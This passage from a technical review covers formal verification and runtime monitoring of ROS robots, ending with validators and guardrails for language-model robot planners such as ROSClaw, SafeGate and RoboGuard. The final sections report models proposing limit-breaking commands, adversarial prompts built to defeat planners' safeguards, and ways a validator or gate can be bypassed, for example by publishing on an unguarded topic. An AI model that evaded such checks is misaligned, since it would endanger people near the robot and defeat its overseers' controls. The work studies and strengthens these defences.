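These bounds depend on execution times from a single recording. If `on_scan` took at most 80 milliseconds in an empty corridor but takes 120 in a crowded store, the robot can take longer than its calculated worst case. A monitor could help by comparing each callback's duration with the value in the model. Dust and colleagues leave open whether one recording is enough. They also assumed that all callbacks share one executor, and the recordings lacked some data about services and their clients.

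### Five robots in Timed Rebeca

A bound on a delay doesn't show whether two robots will collide. In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (November 2025) modelled robots' movements as well as their messages. Models in Timed Rebeca are made of actors, program units that share no data and handle incoming messages one at a time. An actor can schedule a message for later, so the actor for a robot that needs half a second to reach the next cell of the map sends itself an "arrived" message with that delay.

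The model has five square robots, 40 centimetres wide, whose paths cross on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each robot plans a path, stops if an obstacle is too close ahead, and backs off if it has waited too long. The cells are 25.5 centimetres wide. Trinh and colleagues require cells narrower than the robot's length divided by √2 (here 28.3 centimetres), so that the model can't miss a collision that happens between two cells.

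A second rule is that crossing a cell must take more than twice the time between laser scans. With a scan every 100 milliseconds, the speed limit is 0.255 / 0.2 = 1.275 metres per second, and it falls to 0.91 metres per second with a scan every 140 milliseconds.

They checked six configurations and ran a matching ROS 2 simulation five times for each:

| Scan every | Robot speeds (m/s) | Model checker's result | States explored | Failed simulations |
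|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.3 to 0.8 | no violation | 19,264 | 0 of 5 |
| 100 ms | four at 0.3, one at 0.7 | no violation | 20,554 | 0 of 5 |
| 100 ms | 0.4 to 0.9 | no violation | 15,747 | 0 of 5 |
| 100 ms | all 0.5 | collision | 6,816 | 2 of 5 |
| 140 ms | all 0.9 | collision | 3,074 | 3 of 5 |
| 140 ms | 0.6 to 1.0 | collision | 1,740 | 5 of 5 |

In the fourth configuration, all five robots stayed well below the speed limit, but only three of the five simulations passed. A developer who ran just one could easily have missed the problem. Trinh and colleagues attribute the collisions to the robots' identical speeds and waiting times, which brought them to the crossings together. In the successful configurations, the differences between the robots kept them apart.

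A pass applies only to the speeds that were modelled, because the model checker explores different orders of events but gives each robot a fixed speed. A robot with a worn wheel that drives at 0.45 metres per second instead of 0.5 is a new configuration, which may not be safe. The arrival property is also weak, because it requires only that all robots reach their destinations in at least one execution.

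Trinh and colleagues wrote the model and the ROS 2 code by hand and compared them through selected tests, so the two could differ in untested cases. The tests used no physical robot, and the ROS 2 program generated its own laser scans. The model's actors also take messages from an ordinary queue instead of through the executor's wait set. Such a model can therefore miss a collision caused by an 80-millisecond callback. Dust and colleagues' automata represent the callback but not the robot's position.

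The number of states also limits what a model checker can verify. Ten robots on a larger grid, with their paths confined to a 50-by-50 area, produced 434,615 states. With more robots or longer paths, the model checker used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Statistical model checking, which *AS2FM* (2025) brings to ROS 2, needs less memory because it samples executions. However, it only estimates how likely a violation is and can't rule one out.

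### Preparing a robot for monitoring and field tests

The most relevant execution times and speeds for these models come from the robot's actual workplace. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) offers 20 guidelines for collecting such evidence. Eight are for developers, who have to design the software so that others can observe and test it, and 12 are for the quality assurance teams who test it.

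The term "field-based testing" covers three kinds of test. For the inspection robot, engineers could replay recorded scans from the waste store in a simulator, send a duplicate robot into the store, or test the working robot during an inspection. The last is the most realistic, but it puts the plant at risk if the test goes wrong.

Caldas and colleagues developed the guidelines in three rounds. They first read existing surveys to settle their terms. They then drafted eight guidelines from a systematic literature review, and three robotics experts commented on them. The experts asked for more precision and for code examples, so in the third round the researchers searched for more papers and went through open-source ROS repositories. One guideline on writing properties became three, covering logics, specialised languages and scenarios.

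Two questionnaires on whether the guidelines were applicable, clear and useful received 55 answers in total. The answers are reasonable evidence that practitioners understand the guidelines and consider them worth following. Nobody compared robots built with and without the guidelines, so the answers don't show how many more faults a team would find by using them.

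## Can guarantees about single nodes be combined into one about the robot?

The checks described so far each cover one part of the robot, such as an agent's decisions, the messages on a topic or the timing of a node. Researchers use assume-guarantee reasoning to draw a conclusion about the whole robot. They give each node a contract, which states what the node assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when the assumption holds. The results combine if each node's guarantee implies the assumption of the node that receives its output.

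### Two nodes and two contracts

Suppose the inspection robot has a localiser that estimates its position and a planner that uses the estimate to keep the path at least 20 centimetres from every obstacle on the map. Let m be the share of laser points that match the map, e the error in the position estimate, and d the real distance from the path to the nearest mapped obstacle, with e and d in metres.

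| Node | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Localiser | A₁: m ≥ 0.8 | G₁: e ≤ 0.10 |
| Planner | A₂: e ≤ 0.15 | G₂: d ≥ 0.05 |

The planner can guarantee 5 centimetres because it keeps a margin of 20 and the error is at most 15. To combine the contracts, an engineer has to prove G₁ → A₂, here e ≤ 0.10 → e ≤ 0.15. This is true for every e, so A₁ implies G₂. If at least 80% of the laser points match the map, then the path stays at least 5 centimetres from the mapped obstacles.

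Now suppose the engineer installs a cheaper localiser that guarantees only e ≤ 0.25. The proof needs e ≤ 0.25 → e ≤ 0.15, and an error of 0.20 is a counterexample. Both nodes still satisfy their own contracts, but a path that is 20 centimetres from a shelf according to the estimate may touch the real shelf. The failed proof means only that the contracts don't rule out a collision. The engineer could widen the planner's margin to 30 centimetres to tolerate an error of 0.25, but the robot might then not fit through a narrow gap.

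### Contracts that depend on each other

A localiser usually works better when the robot drives slowly. Suppose it guarantees e ≤ 0.10 if the speed is at most 0.5 metres per second, and the planner guarantees that speed limit if e ≤ 0.15. Each guarantee supplies the other's assumption, but this does not prove that both always hold. If the robot drives at 2 metres per second with an error of one metre, both assumptions are false, so neither contract is violated. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe this mutual dependence as a known source of unsoundness, meaning that it can lead to proofs of false conclusions.

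Part of the problem is that a specification of the form "assumption implies guarantee" allows a system to break its guarantee first, as long as its environment breaks the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport point this out in *Conjoining Specifications* and instead require the guarantee to remain true at least one step longer than the assumption. With this change, the argument about the localiser and planner works. Both limits hold at the first step, and neither node can be the first to break its limit, because the other node's limit held until the step before.

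This step-by-step argument works for limits that must always hold. It doesn't show that something will eventually happen, because two nodes that each wait for the other's first message can wait forever without violating a guarantee at any step.

### The Curiosity rover: four methods without a common contract

The 2020 study of the simulated Curiosity rover shows how separate results can fail to meet. The rover visits three waypoints in turn, skips any with high radiation, and keeps its arm and mast closed in strong wind. Cardoso and colleagues checked four parts of it in different ways:

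| Part | Method | One of the properties |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AJPF | After setting off for a waypoint, the agent eventually believes it is there |
| Agent's response to its surroundings | Dafny | The agent chooses no actions until the arm, mast and wheels are ready |
| Messages between action clients and servers | CSP, with the model checker FDR4 | A client that sends a goal eventually receives a result |
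| Assumptions about the surroundings | Monitors | Wind speed and radiation are never negative |

CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes) is a notation for sequences of events. The researchers used it because AJPF can check only agent programs, not the messages between ROS nodes. They added monitors because they didn't consider it feasible to verify the rover's C++ and Python code directly.

Two of these methods work well together. The Dafny model classes the surroundings as "Fine" if wind speed and radiation are both below 5, and a monitor checks the same condition on the running system. The model still doesn't cover every condition the rover could meet on Mars. It includes a proof that the rover is never at waypoint B when the radiation there is too high, but in the model, radiation at B decays over time, so the proof doesn't cover a rise while the rover is parked there.

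The guarantees for the agent and the message-passing fit together less well. The agent can come to believe it has reached a waypoint only if something reports its arrival. The CSP property guarantees only a result, which could be a report of failure, so the guarantee is weaker than the assumption, as with the cheaper localiser. Cardoso and colleagues concluded that using a suitable method for each component is better than using one method for everything, but left linking the results to future work.

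### Rules for chains, branches and joins

Four of the five researchers on that study, Cardoso, Farrell, Ferrando and Fisher, then worked with Luckcuck, the fifth, and Dennis on a way to link them. The journal version of their paper appeared in August 2026. Luckcuck and colleagues begin with the graph of nodes and connections that the ROS tool rqt_graph draws, and simplify it by hand:

1. Remove nodes that are simple, irrelevant to the property, or from libraries that have proved reliable in wide use.
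2. Merge closely related nodes into one.
3. Add components outside ROS, such as a BDI agent.

They then write a contract for each remaining node in first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists". If a node takes an item i from its input that satisfies the assumption A(i), it must eventually produce an output o that satisfies the guarantee G(o):

A(i) → ◇G(o)

The operator ◇ allows for computing time but, as before, sets no deadline.

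Three rules combine the contracts. In each, the connected outputs and inputs must also match.

| Arrangement | What to prove | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| R1: nodes 1 to n in a chain | G₁ → A₂, …, Gₙ₋₁ → Aₙ | A₁ → ◇Gₙ |
| R2: node 1 feeds nodes 2 to n | G₁ → (A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) | A₁ → (◇G₂ ∧ … ∧ ◇Gₙ) |
| R3: nodes 1 to n−1 feed node n | (G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ₋₁) → Aₙ | (A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ₋₁) → ◇Gₙ |

To see why R1 works for two nodes, suppose A₁ holds. Then G₁ holds at some later time. G₁ implies A₂, so A₂ also holds at that time, and G₂ holds at some time after that. "Eventually eventually" means the same as "eventually", so A₁ → ◇G₂.

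R2 doesn't establish that its conclusions hold at the same time. If one node sends commands to an arm and a wheeled base, the rule can show that the arm eventually folds and the base eventually drives, but not that the arm is folded while the base is driving.

R3 has the opposite problem, because its last node needs all its inputs at the same time. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore assume that outputs persist, and leave it to the user to ensure this. On a moving robot, a stored message may become out of date. If a position estimate is accurate to 10 centimetres and the robot then drives for half a second at one metre per second, the stored estimate may be off by as much as 60 centimetres.

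A fourth rule, derived from these, covers loops. It doesn't permit the circular argument about the localiser and planner, because the researchers assume that no contracts depend on each other in a circle. They apply all the rules by hand and hope to use an automatic theorem prover later.

### The ROS Contract Language and Vanda

The ROS Contract Language (RCL) is a text format for these contracts. Each one names a node and lists its inputs and outputs, followed by its assumptions and guarantees. Luckcuck and colleagues wrote one for the server that moves the Curiosity rover's arm. Its input is whether the arm should be down, and its output is a result that can be true or false. The assumption and guarantee are:

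```
assume( TRUE )
guarantee( out.arm_result = TRUE )
```

The assumption `TRUE` means that the server accepts any input, and the guarantee is that it reports success. The earlier CSP check doesn't establish this guarantee, because a result of `FALSE` also satisfies that check. Luckcuck and colleagues describe the CSP properties as going further than the contract, which is true of the order of events but not of the value of the result.

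A contract can also link each variable to a ROS topic. Vanda, the researchers' tool, uses these links to generate a configuration file for ROSMonitoring, which runs the monitors. Vanda also translates the guarantees into RML, the language of one of ROSMonitoring's oracles. For example, the inspection rover's agent must give the command to inspect waypoint i if the rover is there and hasn't inspected it yet. Vanda replaces "if p, then q" with "not p, or q":

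(¬at(x, y) ∨ ¬wayP(x, y, i) ∨ inspected(i)) ∨ command(inspect, i)

Here `wayP(x, y, i)` means that waypoint i is at coordinates (x, y). A star after the whole expression makes the monitor apply it repeatedly.

The formula relates four pieces of information, which ROS nodes often publish in separate messages. If the oracle received a message with the command but no position, `¬at(x, y)` would be true and the monitor would accept any command. In the later version of the contracts, all the variables come from a message type called Snapshot, presumably so that the monitor receives their values together. The code that assembles the snapshot then has to be correct too.

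RCL can't yet refer to services or actions, so Vanda can't generate a monitor for an action server such as the one for the arm.

### Four nodes, four kinds of evidence

The main case study is a Jackal rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. Luckcuck and colleagues reduced its software to four nodes:

| Node | Guarantee | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
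| Localisation | Outputs exactly one position | Code review |
| Navigation | Reports arrival exactly when the estimated position is the commanded destination | 47 simulated drives |
| Agent | Inspects the waypoint, moves to the next one or returns to the entrance | AJPF |
| Radiation Sensor | Classifies readings as green (below 120), orange (120 to below 250) or red (250 and above) | Proof by hand |

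The guarantee for localisation concerns only the number of positions the node outputs, so a node that always output the coordinates (0, 0) would satisfy it even when that position was wrong. The code review found that the message format has room for only one position, so the guarantee could hardly fail. The researchers didn't test the guarantee in simulation because the simulated sensors had no noise, and they suggest tests on a physical robot if a regulator needs stronger evidence.

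For navigation, they sent the rover to random places and compared its final position in the simulator with the goal. The average error was 21.4 centimetres, below the 25-centimetre tolerance they had set for move_base, so they concluded that the node meets its contract. But the worst error was 43 centimetres. Even if the tolerance applies separately to each coordinate, the rover should stop within about 35 centimetres of the goal (25 × √2). At least one drive therefore missed the tolerance, and the average can't support a guarantee about every drive. The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres must also be a mistake, because errors of 8 and 43 centimetres among 47 drives make it at least 3.7 centimetres.

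The proof for the radiation sensor uses Hoare logic, in which each step shows what is true before and after a line of the program. The program is two nested if-statements. The full proofs in the appendix use thresholds of 10 and 20 instead of 120 and 250. The same steps work for either pair, but a proof tool connected to the code would have detected the difference.

### The agent's contract and the formulas that AJPF checked

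AJPF verified, for example, that if the agent believes the radiation is orange or red, it eventually believes it is going to the entrance. As in Safe-ROS, the plan adds the belief about going to the entrance just before it sends the command to move, so the property would hold even if the plan never sent the command.

The contract in the appendix is stricter than these formulas, and no agent can satisfy it as printed. One of its guarantees, which must hold for every number i, is roughly:

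(radiation is orange or red ∨ there is no waypoint i + 1) → return to the entrance

The second condition is presumably meant for a rover that has reached the last waypoint, but nothing in the formula connects i to the rover's current waypoint. For i = 12 there is no waypoint 13, so the left side is always true and the rover must always return to the entrance. Another guarantee requires the rover to go on to the next waypoint after a green reading, and it can't do both. Adding "the rover is at waypoint i" to the second condition would fix this.

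A second conflict would remain. The agent must command an inspection at any waypoint it hasn't inspected, but it must command a return after a red reading. Both conditions can be true when the rover arrives back at the entrance, waypoint 0. AJPF didn't find this conflict because the formula about inspection applies only when the radiation is green.

The researchers also wrote a Dafny version of the agent to show that developers can replace a node with another that satisfies the same contract. This version returns a list of commands, so it can satisfy both guarantees by including "inspect" and "return" in the same list. It also guarantees only a move to *some* listed waypoint, whereas the contract specifies the next one. The two agents therefore passed different checks, neither of which covered the contract as written.

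Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that a node's contract guides its verification but is not formally linked to it. This lets them include nodes that no proof tool can handle. But conclusions drawn from the rules are only as reliable as the match between each contract and the check done on its node. A contradictory guarantee is especially risky because it logically implies every assumption, so the node would appear to fit any other node.

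### What follows for the whole rover?

If the agent's contract is repaired, the rules imply, roughly, that the agent eventually gives the right command for its reported position and radiation level, as long as the radiation readings are not negative.

The proofs that connect the nodes are easy here because localisation assumes nothing, navigation assumes exactly what localisation guarantees, and the agent assumes only that the radiation level is one of the three colours. A larger system with numerical limits, like those in the localiser example, would test the rules better.

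The conclusion is also weaker than one of the system's requirements, that the rover eventually inspects all the waypoints or ends the mission because of high radiation. The navigation contract doesn't guarantee that the rover ever arrives at a waypoint. If a wheel jams, the node can satisfy its contract by never reporting arrival. When a drive fails, the agent's program prints "Failure" and starts no new drive, so the rover could stay where it is with half the store uninspected.

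Another requirement is to continue the inspection unless the radiation is red, but the agent already turns back at orange. This may be a sensible precaution, but people will only notice the difference if they compare the combined guarantee with the requirements.

The researchers found a similar gap when they applied their rules to a rover designed without ROS in the modelling tool Simulink. An earlier project had verified that this rover never runs out of battery. The new rules, applied to its component contracts, yielded only the guarantee that it recharges fully when required. The earlier method started with the desired property and checked that the contracts imply it, whereas the new one derives whatever follows from the contracts. Luckcuck and colleagues consider the new method more flexible because it may reveal properties that nobody specified in advance. Starting from the desired property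 seems better for a robot with known hazards, because a missing guarantee then shows up as a failed proof.

Simplifying the graph also limits what the conclusion covers, because if engineers remove a node from the model, no contract describes it and Vanda generates no monitor for it. The paper gives move_base as an example of a library reliable enough to leave out. Farrell and Dennis, who worked on this paper, also worked on Safe-ROS, which exists because move_base can choose unsafe motions. Both judgements may be reasonable, since a library can work well in most missions and still need a safeguard in a nuclear store.

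### How much confidence does mixed evidence justify?

A conclusion about the rover combines a model check, a hand proof, 47 drives and a code review. Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, made an early proposal for expressing confidence in such a mixture. For each component, they record which of three types of method apply:

| Component | Testing | Simulation-based testing | Formal methods |
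|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | yes | no | no |
| Planner | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent | yes | yes | yes |

They argue that confidence is highest when a component has passed several types of check. A formal proof usually covers a simplified model, whereas a test runs the actual code but covers only some cases. Each can therefore make up for the other's weaknesses, so combining them seems a better starting point than ranking every proof above every test.

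The table doesn't yet give a measure for the whole robot. In their example, applying the chaining rule twice shows that if the detector receives valid input, the agent eventually returns the shortest obstacle-free path. This guarantee depends on the detector finding every obstacle. If it misses one in 5% of images, no proof about the planner or agent can make up for the error. An overall measure should therefore depend heavily on the weakest component, rather than on the number of entries marked "yes".

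The entries also don't record how good a check was. Navigation in the waste store would be marked "yes" for simulation-based testing despite the 43-centimetre error. In the 2026 paper, the researchers still leave calculating confidence, particularly for systems with loops, to future work.

### Can monitors cover the gap?

Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues suggested in 2020 that monitors could support components that developers can verify only with low confidence. Luckcuck and colleagues now generate a monitor for each contract and call the monitors a safety net. They argue that if no monitor detects a violation during a run, the nodes kept their guarantees and the combined property holds for that run. This argument doesn't depend on an informal match between a model and the code, because the monitors check the code's output. If a programming error made the radiation sensor's node report a reading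 of 300 as green, its monitor could detect the error regardless of what the hand proof had established.

Vanda translates guarantees but not assumptions. Luckcuck and colleagues reason that one node's assumption normally follows from another node's guarantee, so checking both would duplicate work. They acknowledge that this doesn't apply to assumptions about the surroundings. One such assumption is that the radiation sensor's readings are not negative. If a faulty detector sends −1, the program classifies it as green because −1 is below 120. The guarantee covers only readings of zero or more, so the monitor does not flag a violation and the rover goes on to the next waypoint. The Curiosity study had a monitor for this assumption. Luckcuck and colleagues say Vanda could translate assumptions in much the same way as guarantees, and adding at least those about sensors looks worthwhile.

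Monitors also can't check a guarantee about something that no node measures. In the drive that ended 43 centimetres from its goal, the researchers could calculate the error because the simulator supplied the rover's true position. A monitor in a real waste store would receive only the estimated position. If that estimate matched the goal, the monitor would detect no violation of the navigation guarantee.

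## Do these checks work when a language model makes the plans?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can now turn a typed instruction such as "inspect the barrels, but keep away from the loading bay" into ROS commands. The language model generates each command as it goes instead of choosing from a plan library, so a model checker such as AJPF has no set of plans to explore. A monitor can't follow the language model's reasoning either, because, as *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) points out, it can observe little more than the outputs. Researchers have therefore moved the checks to outputs with a fixed form, such as a single command or a written plan.

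### ROSClaw: a validator between the model and the robot

Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, connect ROS 2 to OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs language-model agents. The model acts through eight tools, which are functions it can call, for example to publish on a topic or send an action goal. A command goes through these steps:

1. A ROS node lists the robot's topics, services and actions. ROSClaw adds this list and the speed limits to the model's instructions.
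2. The model proposes a tool call, such as publishing a forward speed of 1.2 on /cmd_vel.
3. The validator checks that the call uses a permitted interface and that the velocity is within the limits. In the experiments these were 1 metre per second and 1.5 radians per second.
4. If the call passes, ROSClaw sends it to the robot. If not, the robot receives nothing and the model receives the reason, so that it can try something else.
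5. An audit log records what the model observed and proposed, what the validator decided, and what happened.

On a TurtleBot3, the language model was allowed to publish on /cmd_vel, send goals to Nav2 and read the sensors, but not to call services or change parameters. Without these restrictions, it could have avoided the speed limit by publishing on another topic. A separate emergency stop works independently of the model.

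### Four models and 40 tasks

Cardenas and colleagues gave four models 20 ordinary tasks ("Move forward 1 m"), 10 open-ended ones ("Do a little dance") and 10 that encouraged them to break the limits ("Maximum speed, no limits"). Each model attempted each task ten times.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Limit-breaking prompts with at least one blocked command |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.5% | 14% |
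| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.8% | 43% |

Llama 4 proposed forbidden actions 4.8 times as often as GPT-5.2. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. The table is evidence that the choice of model matters, but it is less useful for choosing one because newer models have come out since.

No forbidden command reached the robot, but the test could hardly have produced any other result, because the researchers counted an action as forbidden only if the validator blocked it. The table would therefore omit any dangerous command that the validator allowed, such as driving at a person at 0.9 metres per second, which is within the limits.

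The models also behaved differently within the limits. When told to "shake and bake", an American expression for hurrying up, Claude turned the robot from side to side and then drove it forward, while Llama 4 only drove it forward for a second.

The researchers also compared ROSClaw with ROSA, a framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that likewise gives a language model tools for ROS. Both used GPT-5.2 and enforced the same limits. When the model's instructions didn't mention the numerical limits, it proposed forbidden actions on 22% of the limit-breaking prompts with ROSA and 12% with ROSClaw. Stating the limits reduced these figures to 14% and 9%.

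Blocking a command doesn't always lead the model to propose a better one. Some models kept sending the same command, which accounted for 31% of Llama 4's failures. ROSClaw has no automatic limit on these retries. Agent-C avoids the problem by restricting the model's output during generation. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), this raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about sequences of actions from 83.7% to 100%. The model also became slightly more useful, because it produced a permitted alternative instead of only having its call blocked.

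### Bounded commands or reasoned decisions?

Cardenas and colleagues call ROSClaw's limits "enforced invariants, not formal safety certificates". The speed limit applies to every velocity command the model sends through ROSClaw, but not to the commands Nav2 generates after the model sends it a goal, so Nav2 needs its own limit. Collision avoidance also needs other software.

The guarantee for a BDI agent is of a different kind:

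| | BDI agent checked with AJPF | Language model behind a validator |
|---|---|---|
| What the check covers | Every choice the agent can make, given the modelled percepts | Each command that the model proposes |
| When it happens | Once, before the robot runs | At every tool call |
| Example of a guarantee | Whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually stops the robot | No velocity command sent through the tools exceeds 1 metre per second |
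| A new kind of instruction | Needs new plans and a new check | Needs neither, if the permitted interfaces suffice |

The validator can reject a drive command, but it can't make the model send a stop command. The model is also slow, averaging 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn. A robot at the speed limit travels 1.3 to 2.3 metres in that time.

ROSClaw has an optional guard that blocks forward motion when the LiDAR detects an obstacle within 35 centimetres. As described, the guard acts when the model proposes a command. It would allow a command to drive at half a metre per second towards a barrel one metre away, and if the command stayed in force, the robot would reach the barrel two seconds later. An unrelated framework, also named *ROSClaw* (2026), simulates each action beforehand to check for collisions. That helps with known obstacles, but the robot still needs a fast safety controller below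 the language model, such as those in Safe-ROS and SOTER.

Some rules depend on earlier actions, for example that the robot may enter a store only after an operator has approved it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves when a gate in front of an agent's tools can enforce such rules. Let L be the set of permitted sequences of completed actions, u the sequence so far and x the next action. The proof needs four conditions:

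- Every action passes through the gate.
- The gate handles one action at a time, with a correct record of u.
- It rejects x whenever the sequence ux is not in L.
- If the gate rejects an action or fails, the action doesn't happen.

The sequence of completed actions, u, starts empty, and the empty sequence is in L, the set of permitted sequences. A blocked action leaves u unchanged, and a released one extends it to another sequence in L, so the completed actions always form a permitted sequence. This argument assumes that every action goes through the check, a condition that is easy to break on a ROS robot because any other node may be able to publish on /cmd_vel.

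The gate also has to distinguish attempts from completed actions. Suppose the model outputs a request to enter the store before the operator has approved it, and the gate refuses. A monitor checking that the model never makes an unapproved request will then report a permanent violation. If the gate blocks everything after a violation, the robot can't enter even after the operator approves. Ferrando's solution is to check whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened. The implementation is for software agents in general and has no ROS adapter.

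### Checking a whole plan with SafeGate

If the model writes out its plan before the robot moves, a program can check the steps together. Model checking is possible again if the plan is in a language with an exact meaning. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) do this in *BehaVerify* for behaviour trees, which specify the order in which a robot tries its tasks, and have connected their tool to ROS. *Soteria* (2026) verifies a language model's plan before the agent calls any tool, assuming each tool behaves as its formal description states. Unlike a check of a BDI agent's whole program, these checks cover only one plan, so each new instruction needs a new check.

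Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present SafeGate, which also checks whether the robot should accept the instruction at all:

1. A language model lists possible hazards, using the command, the scene, the robot's abilities and what is known about the person it serves.
2. SafeGate matches each hazard with a template from a library that people wrote. The template contains conditions that prevent the hazard.
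3. Fixed rules decide whether to authorise the command, reject it or ask the user. SafeGate asks if critical information is missing or no template fits.
4. For an authorised command, SafeGate combines the conditions into a contract. *Invariants* must always hold, *guards* must hold before particular actions, and *abort conditions* halt the robot.
5. A planner writes a plan, and SafeGate checks it against the contract with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.
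6. During the run, a monitor checks the contract before and after each action.

Suppose the contract has the invariant that no box may stand in front of the emergency exit, and the plan is to go to a shelf, pick up a box, go to the exit and put the box down. SafeGate works out the state after each action:

| State | Robot | Box | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | at the dock | on the shelf | holds |
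| s₁ | at the shelf | on the shelf | holds |
| s₂ | at the shelf | in the gripper | holds |
| s₃ | at the exit | in the gripper | holds |
| s₄ | at the exit | in front of the exit | violated |

A speed check would allow all of these actions. SafeGate finds the violation before the robot moves and rejects the command if the planner can't repair the plan within a set number of attempts. A plan with four actions has only five states, so this check avoids the state explosion that slows AJPF. The check assumes that each action works as expected, so the monitor is still necessary.

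In a test with 230 commands, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe ones and 77 of the 83 safe ones. The language model GPT-4o, used alone with a special prompt, also authorised no unsafe commands, but it authorised only 43 of the safe ones. SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for more information. It asked in 28.3% of these cases, while GPT-4o asked in 91.3%.

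These figures don't measure how well the contracts or Z3 work, because the benchmark covered only the first three stages. SafeGate also blocked all 30 scenarios in a separate simulation test before execution, but every scenario was hazardous, so a system that refused every command would have done equally well. Obi and colleagues used the contracts, the plan check and the monitor on a real robot, but report only qualitative results. The formal stages also depend on the language model in the first stage. If it misses a hazard, the contract has no condition for that hazard, so Z3 doesn't check for it.

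### RoboGuard: a proof relative to generated rules

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use one language model to plan and another to write the safety rules. The rule-writing model doesn't receive the user's instructions, so a user can't talk it out of a rule. It receives general principles, such as not harming anyone, and the robot's current map of places and objects. From these it writes formulas in temporal logic. If a person is standing in region 3, it might write

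□¬goto(region_3).

The RoboGuard system turns the formulas into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it, one action at a time. If the plan violates the formulas, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that satisfies them.

The researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, using prompts designed to defeat the planner's own safeguards. The share of these prompts that succeeded fell from 92.3% without RoboGuard to 2.3% with it. On a real Jackal robot, it fell from 100% to 0%. The robot still completed all the safe tasks.

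Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the generated formulas, whatever the planner proposes. They attribute the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable formulas, for example when the model that writes them had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. Preventing that model from reasoning step by step raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests, even though the proof held in both cases.

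A formula about commands can also miss what the robot does. The command goto(region_2) satisfies the formula above, even if the navigation software takes the robot through region 3 to get there.

In the tests by Obi and colleagues, RoboGuard authorised 39 of the 100 unsafe commands. This is compatible with the results of RoboGuard's own tests, which used behaviours that its general principles cover fairly directly, whereas SafeGate's benchmark also included less obvious hazards. Obi and colleagues built that benchmark themselves, so it may favour their system.

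### When a language model writes the wrong rule

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) measured how often language models translate requirements correctly. Six models each translated 15 requirements five times, giving 450 formulas. The proportion of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

One requirement was to permit a manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17% of the translations were correct, mostly because the models reversed an implication. The same mistake could happen with the rule "the robot may drive except when a person is in the aisle":

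- Correct: □(person → ¬drive_allowed)
- Reversed: □(¬person → drive_allowed)

If a person is in the aisle, the reversed formula is vacuously true, even if the robot has permission to drive. A model checker would pass this robot and a monitor would raise no alarm, because both would be correctly checking the wrong rule. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) calls such translations "silent failures".

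Asking the model again may not help, because four of the six models failed to translate the override requirement correctly in any of their five attempts. A majority vote would have confirmed the error. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend inspecting implications by hand and using a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Developers could also test each formula on short runs with a known answer. For example, a run in which a person is in the aisle and the robot has permission to drive must violate the rule, but it satisfies the reversed formula, so the test would expose the mistake.

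The danger is greater when language models write both the plan and the rule used to check it. If both outputs leave out the instruction "skip row 4", the plan visits row 4 and passes the check. *As You Wish* (2026) uses this approach for farm robots and concludes that non-specialists can be sure the robot is satisfying their requests, but passing the check doesn't establish that.

It seems safer to use the model during design and have engineers review the result. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, use a language model to help turn a machine-safety standard into a formula, which ordinary software evaluates while the robot runs:

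d ≥ v_max · T_stop + 1.5 · d_brake

Here d is the distance between the person and the robot, v_max is their greatest relative speed, T_stop is the time the system takes to detect the person and decide to stop, and d_brake is the robot's braking distance.

The formula can give a distance that is much too short, because it allows for the robot's movement during braking but hardly at all for the person's. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.6. If T_stop is 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes in 0.2 metres, the formula requires 2.6 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.56 metres. Braking steadily over 0.2 metres takes 0.4 seconds, in which the person walks another 0.64 metres. The safe distance is therefore 0.26 + 0.20 + 0.64 = 1.10 metres, almost twice what the formula requires.

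### Valid plans with the wrong meaning

Recent work on ROS 2 shows how often a correctly formatted plan can still be wrong. In *Natural-Language to Nav2*, Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn instructions into structured policies, with fields for destinations, forbidden zones and time limits. Their system rejected all 37 faults that the team deliberately introduced, eight of them before they reached the validator. But when four models translated 150 commands each, the system accepted 40 incorrect policies, between 3 and 20 per model. Six of the 40 left out a forbidden zone or a rule about avoiding people that the operator had asked for.

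Checking the names and numbers in a plan can't show that the language model chose the right object. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a robot arm whose interface checks that every object in a tool call exists in the scene. A call that names the wrong cup still passes this check if that cup is in the scene.

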